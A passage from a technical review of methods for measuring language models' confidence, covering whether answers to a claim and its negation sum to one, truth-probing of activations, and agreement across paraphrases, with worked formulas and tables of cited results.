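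Random variation between answers can't explain much of this mismatch. If each answer were equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the average answers to a claim and its opposite would sum to 1, but single pairs would miss that total by 0.3 on average. To test whether such variation was the cause, the researchers drew 80 answers to each request in six of the worlds. With the record in view, Llama's averaged answers still missed by 0.168, compared with 0.184 for single pairs, and Qwen gave the same answer to each request all 80 times.

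Reminding the models that the two probabilities should add up to one didn't reliably help either. It made Gemma more consistent and left Llama's consistency unchanged when the record was in view. Without the record, it increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1.

### Averaging the two answers

A researcher can force the answers to match by turning the answer about the opposite into an answer about the claim and averaging the two:

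R = [q₀ + (1 − q₁)]/2

For answers of 80% to the claim and 60% to its opposite, R is (0.8 + (1 − 0.6))/2 = 0.6, and the opposite gets 0.4. Starting the calculation from the opposite gives the same two numbers.

The repair also improves on the average Brier score of the two original answers, always by δ²/4. If the claim is true, the answer of 80% scores 0.04 and the answer of 60% for the opposite scores 0.36, for an average of 0.20. The repaired answer scores 0.16, an improvement of 0.4²/4 = 0.04. But the repair can do worse than the better of the two wordings, as it does here, since a researcher who had asked only about the claim would have had an answer that scored 0.04.

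In a simulation, repaired answers change what the agents see in the next round, and the guarantee no longer applies. Imel and Qi therefore ran groups of eight agents for five rounds, with and without the repair, in six of the worlds. These are the final Brier scores with the audit record in view:

| Model | Original wording | Opposite wording | Average of the two | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
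| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.116 |

The repair beat the average for every model but beat the better wording only for Gemma. It can still help with the other models, because a researcher usually doesn't know in advance which wording is better.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that answers 50% to everything is perfectly consistent and has a Brier score of 0.25. Before the repair, Gemma scored worse than that with both wordings, although the record it was given contained the answer. Averaging the two answers also preserves any preference for one side. If a model leans towards "red" whatever the evidence, q₀ is too high and q₁ is too low, so the average of q₀ and 1 − q₁ is too high.

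### One model, two readouts

*Beyond Calibration* applies the test to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and to Qwen3.8-27B. The questions concern 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it has to decide whether passages from a medical study support a "yes", support a "no" or are inconclusive.

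For each label, the researchers asked Qwen "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of a yes/no answer and from numbers the model generated when asked for them. In the table, a "yes" is any probability above 50%.

| Readout | Average miss | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
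|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Judging by its first token, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. When the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, Qwen gave an average probability of 11% to the statement that the label applied and 42% to the statement that it didn't, which add up to 53% instead of 100%. When Qwen stated its probabilities as numbers, they added up to slightly more than 100% on average.

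The two readouts probably can't both be direct measures of a single degree of belief. They might both be distorted measures of it, but then we can't treat the level of either one as the model's actual degree of belief.

Rounding partly explains the stated numbers' better result. Two values, 95% and 5%, made up 70% of them, and a model that gives one to a statement and the other to its negation gets a sum of exactly 1 without making a fine judgment. The stated numbers' sums were off by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, and those errors were large. The model accepted both statements or rejected both in the same share of pairs. Jev's sums were off by more than 0.1 more often, in 19.0% of pairs, but usually by much less.

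A model whose answers are close to 0 or 1 could look more consistent just because it has less room to miss. The researchers therefore compared pairs in which Jev's probability for the label and Qwen's first-token probability were within ten points of each other. On these pairs, Jev's average miss was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so more extreme answers don't explain why Jev is more consistent.

Trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the miss either. When the researchers replaced "not X" with the other two labels joined by "or", Qwen's average miss rose to 0.343. In about 30% of these "or" questions, "yes" and "no" combined received less than 80% of the first-token probability, which makes the readings less reliable. Without those questions, the miss was still 0.278. The first-token readout seems to give too little probability to the claim that a label doesn't apply, with either wording.

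Jev's misses were largest when its probability for the label was within 20 points of 50%, averaging 0.142. They averaged 0.018 when the probability was at least 40 points away. Qwen's first-token misses averaged 0.296 and 0.272 in the same two ranges, so they were almost as large for confident answers as for uncertain ones.

The study has no paraphrase control like the one in the miniature worlds. For Jev, the "not" and "or" versions of the same question differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its average miss on the negation pairs. Sensitivity to wording could therefore explain much of Jev's small miss. It is a less likely explanation for Qwen, whose first-token miss was almost three times the difference between the two versions.

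When the researchers asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and Qwen's first-token probabilities to 0.71, when they should have added up to one. Offering the labels as options in one question hid both errors, because the totals were then exactly one.

Even so, the label with the highest first-token probability matched the reference answer for 56.3% of items, compared with 63.8% for Jev and a third for guessing. The two systems also ranked the labels similarly, with a correlation of 0.87 between their probabilities, but the correlation between the sizes of their errors was only 0.18. We would expect this pattern if the answers contained a usable preference plus a separate error in the level of the probabilities. These results favour using the gap between two claims' scores to find which one a model prefers, and they are evidence against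 treating a single yes/no probability as the strength of a belief.

### A near-perfect result from GPT-5

*Beyond Calibration* cites a study with a very different result. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a task that 553 people had done shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. The task included questions about how likely Donald Trump was to win a state and how likely Joe Biden was to win it. The sum of a person's two answers differed from one by 0.248 on average. GPT-5 answered once in the role of each participant, with the same age, gender, education and home state, and the sum of its two answers differed from one by 0.00004 on average.

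GPT-5's average estimates for the two candidates were 84 percentage points apart in Montana and 10 points apart in Georgia, so it didn't give matching answers by saying 50% each time.

But the answers weren't independent. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and it answered the six questions about one candidate winning a state before those about the other candidate. When it reached the second candidate, it could still see its earlier answer about the first and could subtract it from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect that seeing earlier answers had only a minor effect, but they didn't test this systematically.

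GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, while Qwen3.8-27B ran with its reasoning turned off. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reasoning, the visible answers or GPT-5's greater ability. The result does show that contradictions like those in small models aren't inevitable. Showing that GPT-5 is complementary in general would require asking the two questions in separate conversations.

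Complementarity is only one rule of probability. Another is that two events together can't be more likely than either one is. The task tested this rule with pairs such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 broke it in 18.8% of these judgements, and people broke it in 58.5%. A model can therefore give matching answers to a claim and its opposite and still give incoherent answers to related questions.

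### Birds that cannot fly

In 2020 Kassner and Schütze found the problem in much older models when they tested them on negated sentences with a missing word. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from that work in which a model completes "birds cannot" with "fly". The model repeats the usual association between birds and flying even though "cannot" reverses the claim. Yoon and colleagues found that more recent models still give many of the same answers when the question is negated.

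Chen and colleagues compared how models answer questions and write sentences about the same 4,000 commonsense statements. Half of the statements were false, such as "lions live in the ocean". In one task, the model answered a yes/no question about the statement. In the other, it had to write a true sentence from keywords such as "lion", "located at" and "ocean", so it needed to add a negation when the statement was false.

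Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, correctly answered "no" to 81% of the false statements after seeing two worked examples, but included the necessary negation in only 16% of the sentences it wrote about them. With ten examples, ChatGPT answered 86% correctly and included the negation in 78% of its sentences. The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to word association and to how rarely people write down what isn't the case.

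The Flan-T5 result supports the view that a sentence's probability can reflect how people tend to write, even when the model would answer a direct question correctly. ChatGPT's smaller difference suggests that this varies a lot between models, so finding a problem with sentence scores in one model doesn't show that another has it.

### Looking for complementarity inside the model

In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations, with the goal that the probabilities it gives a statement and its opposite add up to one. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern that behaves like truth without using true/false labels. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains and tests this method.

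The researcher feeds the model a statement, such as "The earth is flat", and its negation, and records the activations at the last token of each. A small classifier turns the two sets of activations into two numbers between 0 and 1, p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the classifier to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many pairs:

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two numbers add up to one. If it were the only term, the classifier could bring the loss to zero by giving 0.5 to every sentence. The confidence term, on the right, discourages this by adding the square of the smaller number. The loss is then 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

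Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the outputs can at best show which statements a model believes, not how strongly it believes them.

Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but got 62.1% with GPT-J, the only model in their study with the same basic design as today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple facts and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The classifier had learned to detect the negation. In two of the three layers they examined, it gave average scores of at least 0.968 to sentences without a negation and at most 0.035 to sentences with one. Burns and colleagues adjust the activations to remove this difference, but the same adjustment didn't work for Levinstein and Herrmann.

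Better adjustments might fix that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that the loss can't single out truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also one. The same holds if we replace "commonly believed" with any other property, so a classifier that detected such a mixture could satisfy the loss perfectly.

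Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term in the loss matters more than the consistency term, which enforces complementarity. They trained classifiers on Llama-2-7b with each term alone, using five datasets on which the full method had worked well. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term.

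They attribute this to how researchers build the pairs. The two sentences differ mainly in the feature of interest, so that feature often accounts for much of the variation in the activations, and the confidence term steers the classifier towards large variation. The full method was unreliable on other datasets. Its accuracy was about 54% on one and varied widely with the random starting point on another.

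Probes trained on labelled statements may do better on coherence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the probes needed only small adjustments to fit the rules of probability, with median adjustments between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. But that study compared claims with conditional statements ("Given x, P"), not with their opposites.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended contrast-consistent search to check whether opposite statements get opposite scores. Their pairs consist of a harmful statement and a safe one. They add "Yes" or "No" to each, which gives four scores per pair, and calculate a contradiction index:

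index = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is high when the scores favour agreeing with both statements or disagreeing with both. For example, if the two statements have "yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 and "no" scores of 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. If the "yes" scores are 0.92 and 0.14 and the "no" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, it is 0.20. Another measure, polar consistency, is negative when the "yes" score is higher for one statement and the "no" score is higher for the other.

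A model that is unsure can look contradictory on the index, because four scores of 0.5 give an index of 0.5. The median index was 0.41, not far below 0.5, in the layers of larger models that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy.

Sadiekh and colleagues' most useful addition is a control for the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. They replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which kept the extra word but removed the negation. If the classifier had only detected the extra word, its scores should have stayed about the same. In models with two to nine billion parameters, the replacement changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. The index differed by 0.073 between pairs that used "not" and a mixed set that also included opposites without it. The word "not" also appeared about equally often in the safe and harmful statements, so detecting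 it wouldn't have separated them.

This is good evidence that these classifiers respond to what the negation means. It doesn't show that they detect truth, since people usually also disapprove of saying harmful stereotypes. A classifier that detected social acceptability could also give opposite scores to the two statements and pass the control with "ttt".

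## The view that agreement across paraphrases measures confidence

### Why agreement should follow knowledge

Like complementarity tests, which compare a claim with its opposite, paraphrase tests can check a model without requiring the right answer. They compare the model's answers to the same question in different words. A model that has learned the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" whether the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", "Which city is Australia's capital?" or "The capital of Australia is ___." If the model is guessing, a small change in wording can change its answer. Disagreement across paraphrases should therefore identify answers that are likely to be wrong. The test needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose weights and token probabilities are unavailable.

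Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze gave an early statement of this view in *Strength in Numbers* (2023). They used many different prompts to ask three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, questions from ten multiple-choice datasets, and treated more varied answers as a sign of lower confidence. People wrote some of the prompts, and a language model generated more so that confidence could be measured in finer steps. The resulting scores were better calibrated than the log-probability of the answer to a single prompt.

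In the zsRE results of Hase and his co-authors, models repeated 91.8% of their right answers and 61.4% of their wrong ones when the question was paraphrased. If half of a model's original answers are right, an answer that stays the same is right 60% of the time, since 0.918/(0.918 + 0.614) = 0.60. When the answer changes, the original was right only 18% of the time. So a changed answer is fairly strong evidence that the original was wrong, while a repeated answer is only weak evidence that it was right.

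### Turning matching answers into a score

The simplest score is the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. If four of five paraphrases produce the same answer, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. A researcher can also calculate the share of pairs of answers that match. In the same example, the five answers form ten pairs, of which six match, for a score of 0.6. A third option is the entropy of the answers, which rises as they spread out.

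| How the five answers split | Share of most common answer | Share of matching pairs | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

The share of the most common answer is the same for the last two rows, but the other two scores differ because the answers in the last row are more scattered. A paired probe has only two possible answers, so the last row can't occur, and all three scores rank claims in the same order and have the same AUROC. Their calibration will still differ, because a four-to-one split counts as 80% confidence on one score and 60% on another.

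None of these scores reflects how strongly the model prefers each answer. In the hand-bones example, the model prefers "odd" under all five wordings, so agreement is 1.0. But the probability of "odd" ranges from 0.57 to 0.92, with an average of 0.81. Averaging the probabilities takes the strength of preference into account, but the researcher needs access to them.

Agreement also has a high minimum when there are only two possible answers. If a model guesses at random on each of five paraphrases, at least three answers must match, and the most common answer has an average share of 69%, although the model is right only half the time. For the same model, the share of pairs of answers that match averages 50%, so it is a better choice for paired probes if the researcher wants to interpret the score as a probability.

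### When agreement equals a probability

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, offer a mathematical reason why the share of matching answers could be more than a rough signal. Their argument applies directly to the score gap. Suppose that a claim has an underlying gap g, and that each paraphrase adds some noise e to it. The model prefers the positive version whenever g + e is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with a mean of zero and a scale of one (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), then

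share of paraphrases favouring the positive version = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

where the e in the formula is the usual mathematical constant, 2.718, and not the noise. This is the same formula that turns a score gap into a probability. A researcher who sees only the answers can therefore recover the probability that the model would assign to the claim in an average wording. Yang and his co-authors prove this for two answers and expect it to be a useful guide with more, provided that two of them are much more probable than the rest.

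The share depends heavily on the scale of the noise, because with a scale of s the exponent becomes −g/s. For a gap of 1.6, the share is 83% if the scale is 1, 96% if it is 0.5, and 69% if it is 2. The choice of paraphrases can therefore change the score even when the model's underlying preference is the same. Yang and colleagues found that the noise was often close to the required distribution in their experiments, but this needs checking for each set of paraphrases.

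The proof also concerns the model's own probability, which may be badly calibrated. If the model assigns 95% probability to claims that are true 70% of the time, an agreement score that perfectly matched the model's probability would also be 95%.

Yang and his co-authors gave three small models multiple-choice science questions and had each model reword every question ten times. The best rewording methods were replacing words with synonyms and making the question longer. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, agreement across the longer versions had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own answer probabilities.

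But accuracy fell from 74% to 60%, and the researchers suggest that some rewordings may have destroyed the meaning of the question. One question was about which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and a rewording of it asked both when and where the change happens. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and confidence, was almost the same for agreement (0.509) as for the answer probabilities (0.503). A researcher could probably avoid much of the loss in accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to decide how much to trust that answer.

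### Five templates for each fact

Kissling and colleagues compared agreement across paraphrases with other confidence scores on 7,731 facts, using their five templates per relation. For each fact, a model scored complete sentences such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and the sentence it rated most probable counted as its answer. This resembles a paired probe with more options. Most relations had about six or seven possible answers per fact, and some had 60.

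Suppose four templates favour Afghanistan with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the fifth favours Iran with 0.45. The researchers' agreement score for Afghanistan is 0.8. Their averaged probability is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/5 = 0.6. This average counts the fifth template as zero, although the model may have given Afghanistan a probability of 0.35 there, in which case the full average would be 0.67.

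Their entropy score starts from the average probability for each distinct answer, which is 0.75 for Afghanistan and 0.45 for Iran. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.625 and 0.375, and subtracting their entropy from one gives 0.34. The result would be the same if one template had favoured Afghanistan and four had favoured Iran, as long as the two averages didn't change. The score therefore ignores how many templates favour each answer, which is most of what we mean by agreement, so its results are weak evidence about entropy calculated from the answers in the usual way.

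These are the Brier scores for four of the models:

| Model | One template's probability | Agreement | Averaged probability | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.316 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.083 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 | 0.320 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.110 | 0.163 |

Averaged probability had the best Brier score for all 25 models in the main comparison. It was also usually well calibrated. The researchers measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each group. For Qwen3.5-9B, the error was 0.034 with averaged probability and 0.114 with a single template. Agreement had a better Brier score than a single template's probability for 19 of the 25 models, but the difference was often small. Kissling and co-authors conclude that "simple answer agreement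 is not enough".

They took each model's final answer from the template with the lowest probability when the templates disagreed. This complicates the comparison with a single template. In the example, the final answer is therefore Iran, with an agreement of 0.2 and an averaged probability of 0.09. Such answers are often wrong, and low confidence in a wrong answer gives a good Brier score, so some of the improvement over a single template may come from picking answers whose errors are easy to predict. The comparison between agreement and averaged probability doesn't have this problem, because both scores rate the same answer.

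The scores can still help decide which answers to discard. For Gemma-7B, dropping every answer with an averaged probability below 0.1 raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points and removed less than 30% of the facts.

Models tended to be better calibrated when they had more answers to choose from. This was clearest in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the improvement levelled off at 15 to 20 options. The researchers tested this only with single templates, but paired probes offer just two options, and calibration tended to be worse with fewer options.

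### A new paraphrase or another sample

When a model answers the same question differently on two occasions, the wording may have made the difference, or the model may just have sampled a different answer. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two by taking several samples for each of several paraphrases. The total variance of the answers then splits into two parts:

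total variance = average variance within paraphrases + variance between paraphrases

Suppose a model answers "odd" 90% of the time with one wording and 30% of the time with another. Counting "odd" as 1 and "even" as 0, the variances within the two wordings are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average 0.15. The two rates each lie 0.3 from their mean of 0.6, so the variance between wordings is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.24, and the wording accounts for 37.5% of it. Scherrer and his co-authors split entropy in the same way.

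The researchers needed a version for open questions, where answers can be partly similar. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, calculated the variance at each position in the list across the answers, and added up the variances.

They then asked how best to use a fixed number of queries. With six queries, for example, they could sample one paraphrase six times or six paraphrases once each. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google. The table shows the AUROC of the total variance for GPT-3.5. The researchers call this calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking.

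| Queries | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 paraphrase × 6 samples | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 paraphrases × 3 samples | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 paraphrases × 2 samples | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 paraphrases × 1 sample | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 paraphrase × 12 samples | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 6 paraphrases × 2 samples | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Sampling a new paraphrase added more information than sampling the same one again. Six paraphrases did at least as well as twelve samples of a single paraphrase, with half the compute. Paraphrasing improved AUROC without making the answers less accurate. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, also improved AUROC but reduced accuracy.

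The benefit depended on the model. With twelve queries, spreading them over six paraphrases raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for Llama 2 Base, the version without training for conversation. On Natural Questions, the chat model gained 0.05 and the base model almost nothing. Wording also accounted for a larger share of the variance in the chat model. Cox and colleagues suggest that training for conversation can make a model's answers depend more on the exact wording of a question. If so, paraphrases help most with models whose answers to a single wording are least reliable. All three models are old, so the gains may be different in current ones.

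### Paraphrases against repeated sampling

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, got a different result with 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B. They compared agreement across paraphrases with agreement across repeated samples of the original question, measuring agreement as the share of matching pairs. They also tested their own method, which puts a neutral sentence before the question. The table shows the average AUROC over the 16 models, with ECE in brackets.

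| Test | Paraphrases | Repeated samples | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU statistics | 0.547 (0.406) | 0.577 (0.382) | 0.597 (0.338) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.634 (0.271) | 0.643 (0.224) | 0.722 (0.189) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.773 (0.411) | 0.792 (0.393) | 0.823 (0.166) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.778 (0.165) | 0.812 (0.131) | 0.847 (0.110) |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.828 (0.249) | 0.858 (0.225) | 0.873 (0.160) |
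| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.841 (0.157) | 0.861 (0.142) | 0.917 (0.072) |

Paraphrase agreement ranked answers better than chance on all six tests, and better than the models' stated confidence, which had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54. But it was slightly worse than repeated sampling on every test.

The results for individual models give reason for caution about the paraphrase column. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrases is exactly 0.020 lower than for repeated samples, and the ECE exactly 0.015 higher, for all 16 models. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, all four reported measures shift by the same amount within each model, apart from rounding. Each model's shifts on FActScore match its shifts on the MMLU statistics questions. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce these patterns, and the paraphrase figures on those four tests look more like adjusted copies of other results.

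The remaining two tests, CommonsenseQA and the statistics questions, are both multiple-choice. On CommonsenseQA, the average difference in AUROC was 0.009, and paraphrases did better than repeated samples for five of the 16 models. On the statistics questions, the difference was 0.030, and paraphrases did better for two models. This is modest evidence that paraphrasing was no improvement on these tests, and much weaker evidence against it than if it had done consistently worse in six comparisons.

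### Good ranking with bad calibration

On SimpleQA, paraphrase agreement has a fairly good AUROC (0.773) but a very poor ECE (0.411). Repeated sampling shows the same contrast, with an AUROC of 0.792 and an ECE of 0.393, and the doubts about the paraphrase figures don't apply to these.

For example, suppose a model gets two of ten hard questions right, with an agreement of 0.9 on each, and the other eight wrong, with an agreement of 0.5 on each. Every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, so AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But agreement differs from accuracy by 0.1 on the questions it gets right and by 0.5 on those it gets wrong, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42.

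SimpleQA is hard enough that most models get most of the questions wrong. Their wrong answers agree across paraphrases less often than their right ones, but their overall agreement is still far higher than their accuracy. A researcher could correct for this by using questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each level of agreement are right. That conversion might not hold on an easier test, where half of the answers with an agreement of 0.5 could be right. So agreement can rank answers without an answer key, but turning it into a reliable probability of being right usually requires one.

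### Adding a sentence instead of rewording

Wu, Jiang and Aragam argue that paraphrasing can change what a question means, and that adding a neutral sentence avoids this because the question itself stays the same. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. On the MMLU statistics questions, the added sentences didn't consistently raise or lower accuracy, which suggests that they seldom gave away the answer or misled a model.

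Their score measures how far the distribution of answers shifts when the sentence is present. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it is approximately

score = 1 − ½ × Σ(p − q)²

where p and q are the shares of each answer without and with the added sentence, and the sum runs over all the answers. If a model answers "odd" 90% of the time without the sentence and 60% of the time with it, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91. But a model that gives each answer half the time in both cases gets a perfect 1, although it is completely unsure. The formula measures stability, which isn't quite the same as confidence.

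A simpler version avoids this problem by counting how often an answer given without the sentence matches one given with it. The unsure model would then score 0.5. On SimpleQA, this version had an AUROC of 0.813 and an ECE of 0.155, about as good as the main method. Adding random text from the web instead also worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.801.

Added sentences may not be better than paraphrases in themselves. The researchers compared answers to the paraphrases only with one another, but they compared answers given with added sentences to the answers to the original question. Scoring answers to the paraphrases against the original answers too would show how much of the advantage comes from the type of change and how much from the comparison.

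### What could explain the different results

The two studies used different baselines. Cox and his co-authors repeatedly sampled answers to a randomly chosen paraphrase, while Wu, Jiang and Aragam repeatedly sampled answers to the original question. If some paraphrases are badly written, they worsen the results on both sides of the first comparison, but only on the paraphrase side of the second. Varying the wording could therefore provide useful information, as Cox and his co-authors found, and still do worse than repeatedly sampling answers to a well-written original question.

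The type of task may also affect the results. Rewording a trivia question usually leaves its answer unchanged, but a paraphrase of a statistics problem can change the answer if it drops a condition. In multiple-choice tests, the options also limit how much the answers can vary. The two tests with usable paraphrase figures are both multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions are open-ended.

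More samples might reduce the advantage of paraphrasing, because they show more clearly how the model answers a single wording. On TriviaQA, the advantage of six paraphrases over one fell from 0.059 with six queries to 0.029 with twelve, but on Natural Questions it was 0.028 with both. Wu, Jiang and Aragam used 30 samples per question in their main tests, which could explain part of the difference, but the evidence is mixed.

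How answers were compared mattered in at least one case. When Cox and his co-authors used ordinary entropy, which treats "USA" and "the United States" as different answers, six paraphrases were no better than one on Natural Questions (0.543 against 0.546). Using six paraphrases helped only with measures that account for similarity or meaning. Rewording a question can change how a model phrases its answer, and a crude comparison counts the different phrasing as a sign of doubt.

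Researchers could separate most of these explanations by giving the same models the same questions and collecting 30 answers from the original wording, 30 from a single paraphrase and one from each of 30 different paraphrases. If the original did better than the single paraphrase, the quality of the paraphrases would be part of the problem. If the 30 paraphrases did better than the single one, varying the wording would be adding information that repeated sampling misses.

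## The view that spread across paraphrases says little about calibration

Agreement across paraphrases may rank a model's answers well without showing what probability to attach to them. Calibration compares a model's probabilities with the truth over many claims. Paraphrase spread compares the model's answers to different wordings of one claim, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing whether the claim is true.

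### Two models that separate spread from calibration

Suppose we test two hypothetical models on 100 claims, each phrased five ways. The steady model is 90% confident in its answer under every phrasing and is right on 60 of the claims. The changeable model's confidence ranges from 50% to 90% depending on the phrasing. It averages 70% on every claim, and the model is right on 70 of them.

| | Steady model | Changeable model |
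|---|---|---|
| Confidence under the five phrasings | 0.9 each time | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.16 |
| Claims right out of 100 | 60 | 70 |
| ECE of the average confidence | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score of the average confidence | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Anyone who chose the model with the smaller spread would get the one that is overconfident by 30 points. The opposite pattern is just as possible, because the two models' ECEs would swap if the steady model were right on 90 claims and the changeable one on 40.

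Spread does worsen the expected score for people who use only one phrasing. The average Brier score of the single phrasings equals the Brier score of the average confidence plus the variance of the confidence across phrasings. For the changeable model that variance is 0.02 (dividing by five), so a user who picks a phrasing at random can expect a score of 0.23, instead of 0.21 from the average confidence. The steady model has a larger error, 0.33 either way, none of which comes from the wording.

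Invented models prove only that spread across paraphrases and calibration don't have to be correlated. They might still be correlated in real models, if most errors changed with the wording of the statement.

### Errors that every paraphrase shares

We can write the score gap for paraphrase k of a claim as a sum of three parts:

g_k = b + c + e_k

Here b is the model's belief, c is a bias that affects every paraphrase of the claim equally, and e_k is noise specific to one paraphrase. The mean gap is b + c + ē, where ē is the average noise. Subtracting the mean from a single gap gives

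g_k − mean gap = e_k − ē

Both b and c cancel. The standard deviation depends only on these differences, so it estimates the noise and contains no information about the bias. Adding paraphrases brings ē closer to zero but does not change c.

In the earlier example about the bones of the hand, the mean gap was 1.6 and the standard deviation 0.80. Suppose the model gives "odd" three times the probability of "even" in such sentences, whatever they are counting. This adds 1.1 to every gap, so only 0.5 of the 1.6 reflects belief, which corresponds to 62% confidence instead of 83%. With five paraphrases, the standard error of the mean gap (its likely random error) is 0.80/√5 = 0.36. With 100 paraphrases it would fall to 0.08, but the mean gap would still overstate the belief by about 1.1.

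The belief itself can also be far from the truth, as it was in the models that Churina's group trained on false text.

Other tests can expose some of the bias that paraphrases share, because they change something that paraphrasing keeps the same. Imel and Qi found that replacing a claim with its opposite changed the answers of three small models more than rewording it did. Swapping the two things in a comparison cancels a fixed preference for one word.

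### Why twenty paraphrases can count as two

A bias can also differ from claim to claim. Every paraphrase of a claim about the metal lead contains the word "lead", which can also mean "to guide" or "a dog's leash", and any confusion this causes will affect all the paraphrases. Errors like this look random across many claims, but the paraphrases of any one claim share them. The correlation r between the errors of two paraphrases of the same claim measures how much they share. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

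Suppose that each paraphrase's error has variance s². The sum of n errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different paraphrases. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent errors the variance would be s² divided by the number of paraphrases. The number of independent paraphrases that would give the same variance is therefore

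effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

With 20 paraphrases and a correlation of r = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Writing more paraphrases would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

The spread also makes the average look more precise than it is, because the spread reflects only the part of the error that the paraphrases don't share, which has variance (1 − r)s². With r = 0.5, a researcher who treated the 20 paraphrases as independent would estimate the variance of the average as 0.5s²/20 = 0.025s². The true variance is 0.525s², so the estimated standard error would be too small by a factor of about 4.6.

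### Variation within and between claims

The paraphrases of a single claim can't reveal r, because a shared error looks exactly like a belief. With many claims and an answer key, a researcher can estimate how often paraphrases succeed and fail together. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. They split the variance in whether a model's answers are right into two parts:

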